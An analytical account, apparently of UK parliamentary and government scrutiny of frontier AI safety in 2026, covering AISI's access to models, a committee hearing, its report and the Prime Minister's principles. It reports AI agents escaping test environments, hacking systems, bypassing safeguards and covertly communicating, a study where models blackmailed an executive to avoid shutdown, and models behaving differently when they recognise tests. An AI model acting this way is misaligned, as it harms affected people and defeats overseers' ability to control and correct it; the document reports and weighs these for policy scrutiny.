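He was more reassuring about the incidents. All had happened in testing or development environments, some of which were badly configured, and he said existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He later said that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their countries, and that the risk was "not confined to those with weak or no defences". These claims are compatible if he meant that the people running the agents should have controlled them better. They also suggest that an organisation could meet these standards and still be harmed by somebody else's test.

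Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to help the government respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said he would consider whether cyber security rules and guidance needed to be clearer or stronger. The statement at least partly answered Onwurah's question about what the incidents meant, but it did not address whether companies should have to report incidents or whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

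### American models and British testers

The voluntary system soon ran into trouble. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by the beginning of August the White House had completed its own voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them.

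Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that, according to Politico's sources, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions by publication. Kelly added that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

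An official from the government that made the request had explained the reason for it. Although the official was unnamed, this was better evidence than the science committee had in 2024, when it worried about "suggestions" that companies had withheld models. The explanation also fits Byrne's remark in July about delays.

The committees had not really prepared for this problem. Clifford had warned MPs that companies might break their promises, and the Lords committee had doubted that they would keep cooperating. In this case the companies may have been willing to cooperate until their own government asked them to wait. Narayan had argued that AISI's expertise secured its access. That expertise gave the companies a reason to share their models with AISI, but it gave the White House much less reason to allow it.

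A British law might not have solved the problem either. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but if the White House still objected, companies might release their models later in Britain than elsewhere. A law would have given ministers something to bargain with, but it might also have caused a quarrel with Washington.

The practical loss is hard to judge. AISI regained access to new American models after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is a long time if the purpose is to test a model before the public can use it, though short for a research project. Once the models were on sale, AISI could test them as any customer could, but it would have needed the companies' help to switch off the models' safeguards. AISI was not fully ready to test them anyway. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and did not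 announce until 1 October, about nine weeks later, that it could resume most of its evaluation work (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The government still had not introduced the bill it had promised. On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham had promised at the United Nations on 22 September, the day the new models came out, to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. On 12 October, the day before the business committee questioned the developers, the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its part in this work in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wanted to help the industry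 agree on good practice and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

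## The business committee's hearing of 13 October 2026

The business committee spent the afternoon of 13 October 2026 on AI safety. It listed eleven witnesses in three panels: four researchers, four policy executives from AI developers, and AISI's director with two senior officials. The panels began an hour apart, which left about 15 minutes for each of the first eight witnesses.

### How the business committee came to lead

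In early July, the Business and Trade Committee was examining AI safety only as part of an inquiry into AI and jobs. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister later that month, and by September the government had a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now worked for both this department and the Cabinet Office, and attended Cabinet. Most Commons committees scrutinise a particular department, so the committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It says its remit now covers the whole department, including science.

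The science committee at first kept pursuing the subject. On 4 September its chair, Chi Onwurah, sent Narayan a letter about the summer's incidents, which the House of Commons published. On 16 September Liam Byrne, who chaired the business committee, wrote to the same minister about AI regulation. Byrne's committee then called in the companies and opened an inquiry, although the science committee had more experience of the subject. In 2024 the science committee had asked for a list of the unreleased models AISI had tested or missed, which it never received. The business committee also had some experience, because Charlie Maynard had questioned Narayan closely in July about AISI's tests of particular models.

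Byrne had apparently asked about a letter on AI regulation that Narayan was thought to have sent to Cabinet colleagues. In a reply dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) said there was no such letter, enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*, and welcomed the planned hearing. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The committee had published its invitations to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the day before. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), it said it might ask:

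- whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release
- whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing
- what would stop competition between companies or countries from lowering safety standards, and which international requirements should be compulsory.

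A company could answer all of these questions without mentioning a test result. The question about incidents was the most specific, but a law based on it would need careful definitions. AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. If every circumvented safeguard counted as a serious incident, a regulator might receive so many reports that it missed the important ones.

The witness list may have changed before the hearing. In mid-September, Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (2026) reported that Parliament had invited Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. Coxon was not among the witnesses listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

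### The researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he told the committee that companies were building increasingly powerful models without knowing how to control them. He called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly as it tried to create superintelligence.

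Kokotajlo based this partly on what he had seen at OpenAI. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped publication of some internal research and forecasts. This was first-hand testimony, and the committee could check it by asking OpenAI for the unpublished work. But it described the company as it was more than two years earlier, and he had no such direct knowledge of the rest of the industry.

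When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth by refusing. This is good reason to believe he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about how dangerous the technology is.

Steven Adler, co-founder and chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards, previously spent four years at OpenAI, where his work included testing models for dangerous capabilities. He told MPs that people at OpenAI had resisted calling its technology "dangerous", and pointed out that avoiding the word did not make the technology safer. He accepted that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024, which makes his account more believable but less useful as a guide to OpenAI in 2026.

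If the two men were right, MPs should read companies' published tests more cautiously. A company that holds back research because it is alarming will look safer in public than its own staff think it is, so a system card with no worrying results would be weaker evidence of safety. However, Koopman did not report which research OpenAI had held back, and a suppressed test result would matter more than a suppressed forecast.

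Geoffrey Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, and had since left to co-found an organisation called Resolution. He was probably the witness best placed to explain how far MPs should trust AISI's tests, because he had helped to lead its research and no longer had to defend it. He had also worked for years on a basic problem with testing, which is that people may not recognise a bad answer from a system that knows more than they do. In 2018 he and two colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that each would expose the other's mistakes.

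Aengus Lynch had led one of the best-known experiments on harmful behaviour by AI agents, published with Anthropic in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. He and his colleagues adapted the blackmail test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and ran it on 16 models from several developers. In their version, the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

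Critics said the scenario was contrived. The researchers had left the models few other options and put the damaging information right in front of them, so a model might have treated it as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Lynch and his colleagues accepted that the set-up was artificial, and said they knew of no such blackmail in real use. But in another version of the test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

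This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate. It doesn't address the point about the lack of options, but the study did show that models other than Anthropic's behaved this way.

### A five per cent chance of a plot

Koopman also reported that a former OpenAI researcher had told MPs about an Anthropic employee who saw a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. The committee therefore heard this estimate second-hand.

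The five per cent figure is a different kind of number from Lynch's 96 per cent, which is a count. His team ran the scenario 100 times with each model, and Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of its 100 runs. The true rate under those conditions is probably between about 90 and 99 per cent, and others can repeat the experiment to check the result.

The employee's five per cent is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something. A person who thinks an event has a five per cent chance of happening should be willing to bet on it at odds of 19 to 1. The figure cannot be calculated from past frequencies, because there are no comparable cases of AI development in which to count plots.

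A single forecast of this kind is also almost impossible to prove wrong. Suppose one expert gives a five per cent chance of a plot and another gives one per cent. If no plot occurs, the first expert had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent, so the result favours the second by only 99 to 95, which is very weak evidence. If a plot does occur, the result favours the first by five to one, but that evidence comes too late to help the committee prepare.

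People can build a record by making many forecasts. If a forecaster is good, about one in 20 of the events they give a five per cent chance should happen. But nobody has such a record on AI plotting against humanity, and skill at predicting elections or test scores may not carry over.

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from 10 per cent, the low end of Geoffrey Hinton's range, to Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun thought such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

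Surveying many experts does not entirely solve the problem. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a five per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was limited to such outcomes caused by people losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The wording probably affected the answers a good deal.

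It is also unclear which AI the employee meant, by what date, and what would count as a plot. A plot might also fail. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. If the chance of a plot were five per cent, and a plot had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of disaster from this cause would be 0.5 per cent. That is still far too high for something that might kill everyone, but it is a tenth of the figure MPs heard.

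A committee can use a number like this to ask more questions, such as why it is five per cent and not 0.1, what evidence would raise it to 20, and whether the employee's colleagues agree. It can't put the number into law, because no inspector could check whether a company had kept the chance of a plot below some limit. A committee may also reasonably decide that even a small chance of an enormous harm justifies spending money on finding out more, as Lord Strasburger suggested to peers in 2024 with a comparison to fire insurance.

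A regulator can use a measured rate more directly, by comparing it between models, requiring a company to reduce it and then running the test again. But committee members may wrongly assume that the rate holds in conditions the testers never tried.

Test results can also change a personal probability. If someone thinks there is a five per cent chance that a model is plotting, a test that catches half of all plotting models and wrongly flags one per cent of the others should change that estimate. It should rise to about 72 per cent if the model fails the test and fall to about 2.6 per cent if it passes.

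But a plotting model would have a strong reason to recognise tests and behave well in them. If the test would catch only one plotting model in 20, a pass lowers the chance that the model is plotting from 5 per cent to only 4.8 per cent. Michael Cohen made essentially this argument to MPs in January 2023. Whether he is right depends on how well the tests catch models that try to pass them. Researchers can study this by training models to hide things and seeing whether testers find out.

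Companies sometimes offer a written argument about risk rather than a gut feeling or a single test result. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It was published with an internal review and a review by METR. The report resembles the safety case that John McDermid described to peers in 2023, because critics can challenge each step of the reasoning.

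The report covered the models Anthropic was using in the summer of 2025, which were well out of date by the hearing, and Anthropic had an interest in finding its own products safe. Still, the report would have given MPs a good follow-up to the five per cent figure. They could have asked Anthropic for its latest assessment and asked whether any staff who worked on it thought the risk was much higher.

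### The companies

Anthropic was on the next panel, at three o'clock. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it had put the researchers' evidence to the companies immediately. This was better than the science committee's arrangement in 2023, when MPs waited four weeks to raise Cohen's argument with the companies.

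All four companies sent people who worked on policy. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak hosted the Bletchley Park summit and founded AISI. OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta had appeared together before the Lords committee in November 2023, when Larter worked for Microsoft. Such witnesses can commit a company to a position on regulation, but they are less likely to know what went wrong in a test than the people who ran it.

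Asked about rogue AI, OpenAI replied, "I cannot assure the committee", and warned that more incidents might come to light, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to sound reassuring, so its refusal to do so deserves to be taken seriously. The refusal was also sensible, because companies run so many agents that they are unlikely to have examined every run closely. If agents had misbehaved in five runs and the company had checked a random tenth of all its runs, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that it had found none of the five. MPs needed to know how many past runs OpenAI had searched, and how, to tell whether its warning came from a thorough search that was still going on or from a company that had barely looked.

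Byrne said there had been "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules themselves. He wanted Parliament to write new rules, and disagreement among the companies helped his case, so another listener might have chosen a milder word. But the companies' records make serious disagreement easy to believe. In 2023 Larter and Sherman had disagreed in front of peers about whether the government should license developers. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on outside evaluation and on reporting serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it.

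If all four companies had supported compulsory testing, ministers could have legislated without much fear of losing their cooperation. Their disagreement gives each company a reason to resist any rule that suits its rivals better. It also makes a purely voluntary system less reliable, because the company that objects most to testing is free to do the least.

Compulsory incident reporting should have been easier for AI developers to accept, since they already faced it elsewhere. EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company could hardly argue that reporting was impossible, though it could ask Britain to accept the same reports instead of requiring new ones.

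The committee also questioned the companies about their work with AISI. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) quoted a statement that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release. Yet within weeks both companies had released models that AISI had not tested first, reportedly at the White House's request. A witness could therefore have truthfully described a close relationship with AISI but been unable to promise that it would test the next model before release.

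### AISI and the officials

The third panel consisted of Henry de Zoete, AISI's director; Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the new business and science department. Little's attendance was useful because the committee did not usually scrutinise the Cabinet Office, where Narayan spent part of his time.

De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI, so he and Booth-Smith had both worked in Downing Street in 2023. As AISI's director, de Zoete was now responsible for testing the products of Anthropic, which his former colleague represented. Matt Clifford, who had worked with both men on the summit, was also joining Anthropic. Neither de Zoete nor Booth-Smith did anything wrong by taking his later job, but the Lords committee had worried about this kind of closeness in 2024, when it asked for stronger protection against regulatory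 capture.

Byrne's main conclusion from this panel was that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", which he called an admission by senior officials. His account agrees with Narayan's letter three weeks earlier, in which every option was still under consideration, and with press reports that ministers were struggling to settle the scope of a bill. Labour had promised binding rules in its manifesto more than two years before the hearing. Byrne's conclusion, which concerns the government rather than the technology, is one of the better-supported claims from the hearing.

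The day before the hearing, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

These measures would mostly help Britain withstand or recover from an attack, but would not give AISI a right to test models before release. The bill mainly covers organisations that could become victims, such as hospitals and energy companies, and the firms that run their computer systems. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report it, but the developer that had lost control of the agent might not. The committee said it would compare the bill's protections with the evidence it heard about companies' safety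 testing and incident reporting.

Narayan also wrote that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own models, and that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. In May 2024, the government had told peers that AISI had about 30 experts. AISI was also publishing far more detailed results than it had then, but it still could not test a model that a company withheld.

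On the day of the hearing, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, announced another government body to judge claims about AI risk. The AI Threat Assessment Centre would draw on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Constantin, its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers a single version of the truth.

McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He was most worried about biological weapons, although the misuse he feared had not yet happened. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian* that states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies existing expertise, and materials, equipment and delivery remain major obstacles.

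The science committee had recommended in 2024 that the security services lead the assessment of existential risk. The services can combine AISI's tests with intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do, which no company or academic can. But if the centre gives ministers a single agreed view, a committee may never learn that some of the experts who contributed to it disagreed.

Byrne's committee had planned the session as part of its work on the UK's economic strategy for AI. The day after the hearing, it announced a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance that would stay open after individual pieces of work finished. Members agreed the inquiry's first report four weeks later.

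## The November 2026 report on AI safety and the Prime Minister's reply

The business committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, five weeks after questioning the developers. The committee, made up of seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, argued that Britain would get the full benefit of AI only if people trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust.

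The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee estimated that AI could add up to £38 billion to economic output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures are based on the top of an OECD range, in which AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The bottom of the range would give roughly £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

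In its opening pages, the committee relied on incidents and expert opinion to describe the dangers. It wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It took its concern about biological weapons from the annual speech by the head of MI5. Its central claim, that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks, rests on answers given near the start of the 13 October hearing, probably while the researchers were still speaking. AISI's measurements of how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks would have supported the point about AI's advance. The ability to manage risk is harder to measure because nobody has a similar scale for it.

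### Ten gaps

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
2. no statutory powers to get access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
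6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee did not think any single approach could deal with all of these, and suggested that five might be needed together. Targeted laws would address known risks. A statutory duty to prevent harm would go further, because developers would also have to look for risks that Parliament had not listed. British employers have had a general duty of this kind since 1974, when Parliament required them to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. Such a duty can still apply when technology changes, but a company may not know whether it has done enough until a court decides.

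The other three approaches were digital rights with remedies for people whose rights are infringed, criminal penalties for using models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

### How much risk to accept

Most of the other powers depend on the missing risk thresholds, because a regulator can't sensibly block a model without knowing how much danger is too much. The committee said the government must ultimately set that limit, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers. Developers now largely set it themselves.

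Britain already has such limits for other dangerous activities. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive proposed that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no more than one in 5,000 a year. It also set limits on the risk to each individual. It needed both because an accident that could kill many people may add very little to each person's risk. Suppose an AI model had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 people in Britain. In a population of about 70 million, this would add about one in seven million to each person's yearly risk of death, well below the one in a million that the executive considered broadly acceptable. But the chance of the accident would be 50 times the executive's limit for major sites.

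Nobody can yet estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers estimate how often a valve or a pressure vessel will fail. Rough points out that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A regulator would probably have to base its thresholds on things that testers can measure, such as whether a model can take over a well-secured network without help. Someone would still have to judge how much each measured ability adds to the danger. Because that judgement is partly political, there is a good argument for giving it to people whom voters can remove from office.

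### Access and verification

The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release. The best evidence for this was that American developers had withheld new models from AISI for 17 days in September at the White House's request. The interruption mattered because AISI's tests of unreleased models had, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, found dozens of vulnerabilities.

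A legal right to see a model before release would not alone ensure a good test, because a developer could comply by handing over the model two days before launch. Charlie Maynard had complained in July that AISI had too little time with some models to reach more than interim results. Parliament would therefore need to set a minimum testing period. It would also need to make sure testers got the version the company planned to release and, for some tests, a version with the safeguards switched off.

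Early access to AI models gives defenders time to prepare, but the committee pointed out that finding new vulnerabilities with AI protects essential services only if people can identify the affected systems and fix them. For example, a hospital that takes six months to update its software gains little from a warning six weeks before a model's release.

The committee listed verification separately from access. Access lets AISI run its own tests, but an outsider verifying a company's claims must also check how the company reached them. For instance, if a company says its filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, a verifier needs to know which requests the company tried, what it counted as blocked and what happened in the other 1 per cent.

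Disagreements between companies and AISI are likely even if everyone is honest. A company might find no dangerous behaviour in 50 runs while AISI, with better tools or more time, finds some in three runs out of ten. The committee noted that the voluntary system does not guarantee any action when AISI's assessment differs from the company's. The company decides whether to release the model, so in practice its own assessment prevails.

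The committee also thought Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance, which means testing and checking AI systems for customers. It cited two answers from the April hearing at which Dame Wendy Hall had praised AISI. But a larger assurance industry would not necessarily be independent. A firm that relies on a developer for fees has a reason to avoid offending it, as does an evaluator that relies on a developer for access. Parliament could reduce the problem by having a regulator choose the verifier and charge the developer.

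### Evidence before release

At present, anyone who wants to stop a release has to persuade the developer that its model is dangerous. A requirement for evidence of safety before release would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show that the model was acceptably safe. Stuart Russell urged this change in his evidence to peers in 2023.

Tests alone could rarely show this. If a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that an agent would cause serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, the developer would need about 30,000 test runs without a failure. If customers gave the agent ten million tasks a day, it could still cause serious harm up to 1,000 times a day without exceeding that limit. Even this assurance would apply only if the test tasks resembled what customers asked for and the agent did not behave differently when it recognised a test.

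Developers would therefore also need a safety case, an argument that their test results would carry over to real use, and a regulator would need staff who could find flaws in it. Judging a safety case would be slower and more subjective than comparing a score with a pass mark, but a model trained to do well on a known test could pass the test and still be unsafe.

### Reporting incidents and stopping a release

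The committee said that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. One case from the summer suggests what a reporting law would need to cover. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

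A reporting deadline would have dealt with only part of that delay, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. A law would probably also need to require companies to monitor their agents, and it would need to cover warning signs that have not yet hurt anyone outside the company. According to the science committee chair's September letter, published by the House of Commons, OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face. A rule that applied only to outside victims would not have covered the message board by itself.

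The power to stop a release would matter most when a company and AISI disagreed about a serious danger. In July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had accepted that Britain could not prevent the release of a dangerous model. The committee listed the lack of powers to "restrict or halt" deployment as a gap. A power to restrict would be useful because a regulator could limit a model to approved users while testing continued, which would do less damage than a complete ban if the alarm proved false.

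Some MPs also proposed an emergency power. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government close datacentres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. This could help if the system was running in Britain, but it would not stop a model running in an American datacentre or copies that people had downloaded to their own computers. Ministers would also have to recognise the emergency in time. A power to delay a release would give them more time to act, but it would need a threshold for using it before anything had gone wrong.

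### AISI and the case against a regulator

The committee stressed that AISI "is not a regulator". It said voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made the institute's work possible, and it wanted to protect and strengthen both. Protecting them is the main reason to keep AISI separate from any body that enforces the law. Developers might show testers less if the same people could fine them or block their products. AISI also pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and some of its researchers might leave if they had to work on inspections and legal disputes.

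British aviation has a similar division of work. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash in order to prevent more crashes, and leaves enforcement to the Civil Aviation Authority. But separation would only partly protect AISI, because a regulator would want AISI's test results, and developers would soon realise that a bad result could lead to a ban.

There are also good arguments against a new regulator. In a Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation. He had belonged to the government that introduced this approach, so his support was not surprising. Still, a medicines regulator knows far more about medicine than a new AI body would, and both would have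 to compete with AI companies for technical staff. The business committee itself warned that the government could not manage AI safety without the right skills.

Harper's approach works best for particular uses of AI. A medicines regulator can decide whether a diagnostic tool is safe for patients, but no existing regulator is clearly responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model is too good at hacking. That problem arises before the developer has sold the model to anyone. One could argue for creating a small regulator for only the most capable models and leaving nearly everything else to the existing bodies.

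Compulsory testing raises different objections. Narayan argued that AISI's access was tenuous and that nobody should change the system without showing that a law would work better. Companies might release new models late in Britain, or not at all, because it is a much smaller market than the United States. British companies would then be slower to get better tools, including tools for defending themselves. A compulsory test could also give people false confidence if it measured the wrong thing.

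Narayan's objection has been less persuasive since September, when AISI lost access even though no British law had provoked the loss. A law would also protect companies that cooperate from being undercut by rivals that do not. However, ministers would have to decide whether to enforce it against companies that were following their home government's wishes. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

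### The AISI letter

Twelve days after the report came out, Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, how he planned to deal with AI-enabled attacks and with systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe. Byrne asked this at the Liaison Committee, whose members, mostly chairs of other Commons committees, question the Prime Minister.

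Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had received the day before from AISI's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but that one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

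The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the directors' main conclusion. They believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". The warning is serious, but it gives no probability or timeframe. A minister could reasonably take it to mean a 10 per cent chance or a 60 per cent one.

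The directors also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is an absence of evidence, but it deserves attention because the directors' job is to look for such evidence. It also complicates the business committee's proposal on safety evidence. If nobody can yet prove that a more powerful system will be safe, a law requiring strict proof would effectively ban such systems. A law requiring only a good argument would allow some of them, and the regulator would have to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable.

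The letter also makes the gap on models used inside companies more important. A company that uses an unreleased model to design the next one may take a serious risk long before it sells anything. If the law required testing only before public release, the tests would come too late to address that risk.

Burnham went a little further than the passages he read out. He told the Liaison Committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that he had warned AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". The directors had not used those words in the passages he quoted, and had twice called the matter highly uncertain. But the letter was not Burnham's only source, as he had also been talking to companies and other leaders.

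He offered one statistic of his own, that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the totals, the scale of the problem is hard to judge, because seven reports after six would fit his description as well as 700 after 600. Organisations may also have become better at recognising AI's role in attacks, or more willing to report it. The increase is worrying, but the statistic does not show how much of it came from more capable models.

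### Four principles

Burnham then set out four principles:

- **Control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly while working inside the companies.
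- **AI for good.** Governments and developers should maximise the benefits, and keep powerful models in the hands of people who will use them well.

Byrne said Burnham's four principles echoed much of his committee's report. The principles on transparency and verification correspond closely to two of the report's ten gaps, and the suggestion of placing experts inside companies might help testers who get too little time. Burnham's list did not include risk thresholds, legal liability or protection for whistleblowers. When he set it out, he did not say which principles, if any, would become law. Agreeing to all four would not commit a developer to giving AISI its next model.

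The fourth principle may be the hardest to apply. The developer of an open-weight model cannot keep it from bad actors, so the principle, taken literally, would rule out releasing the most capable models openly. That would be a large policy change, and it would most affect the Chinese developers whose open models the business committee had discussed. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation, which gives the government room to interpret this one less strictly.

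### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would really go along with what Burnham had proposed. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how it was "using AI to keep AI safe".

Byrne did not name the evaluator, but the case matches METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. The subject differs slightly from Byrne's description, as METR examined how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

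Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing a document that explains how to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors, and readers could not judge whether each redaction was necessary.

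The assessment was still more useful than a company's unsupported word, because METR had seen the hidden evidence and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, concluding that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Parliament could learn METR's conclusion but could not check most of the reasoning behind it. One solution would be to give the full version to AISI, which could tell MPs whether it agreed. A committee could also ask to read it in private, though few members could assess it without expert help.

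The case also shows that developers currently set their own thresholds. Anthropic wrote the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, and it also decided when that threshold had been met. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

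Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. "Even they are becoming worried," he told Byrne. His reply suggests that at least some companies might accept new rules, but it does not show whether they would accept verifiers who could publish evidence against a company's wishes, which is what Byrne's example was about.

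### International principles before a British bill

At the beginning of December, the government planned to seek international agreement on common safeguards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the central principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

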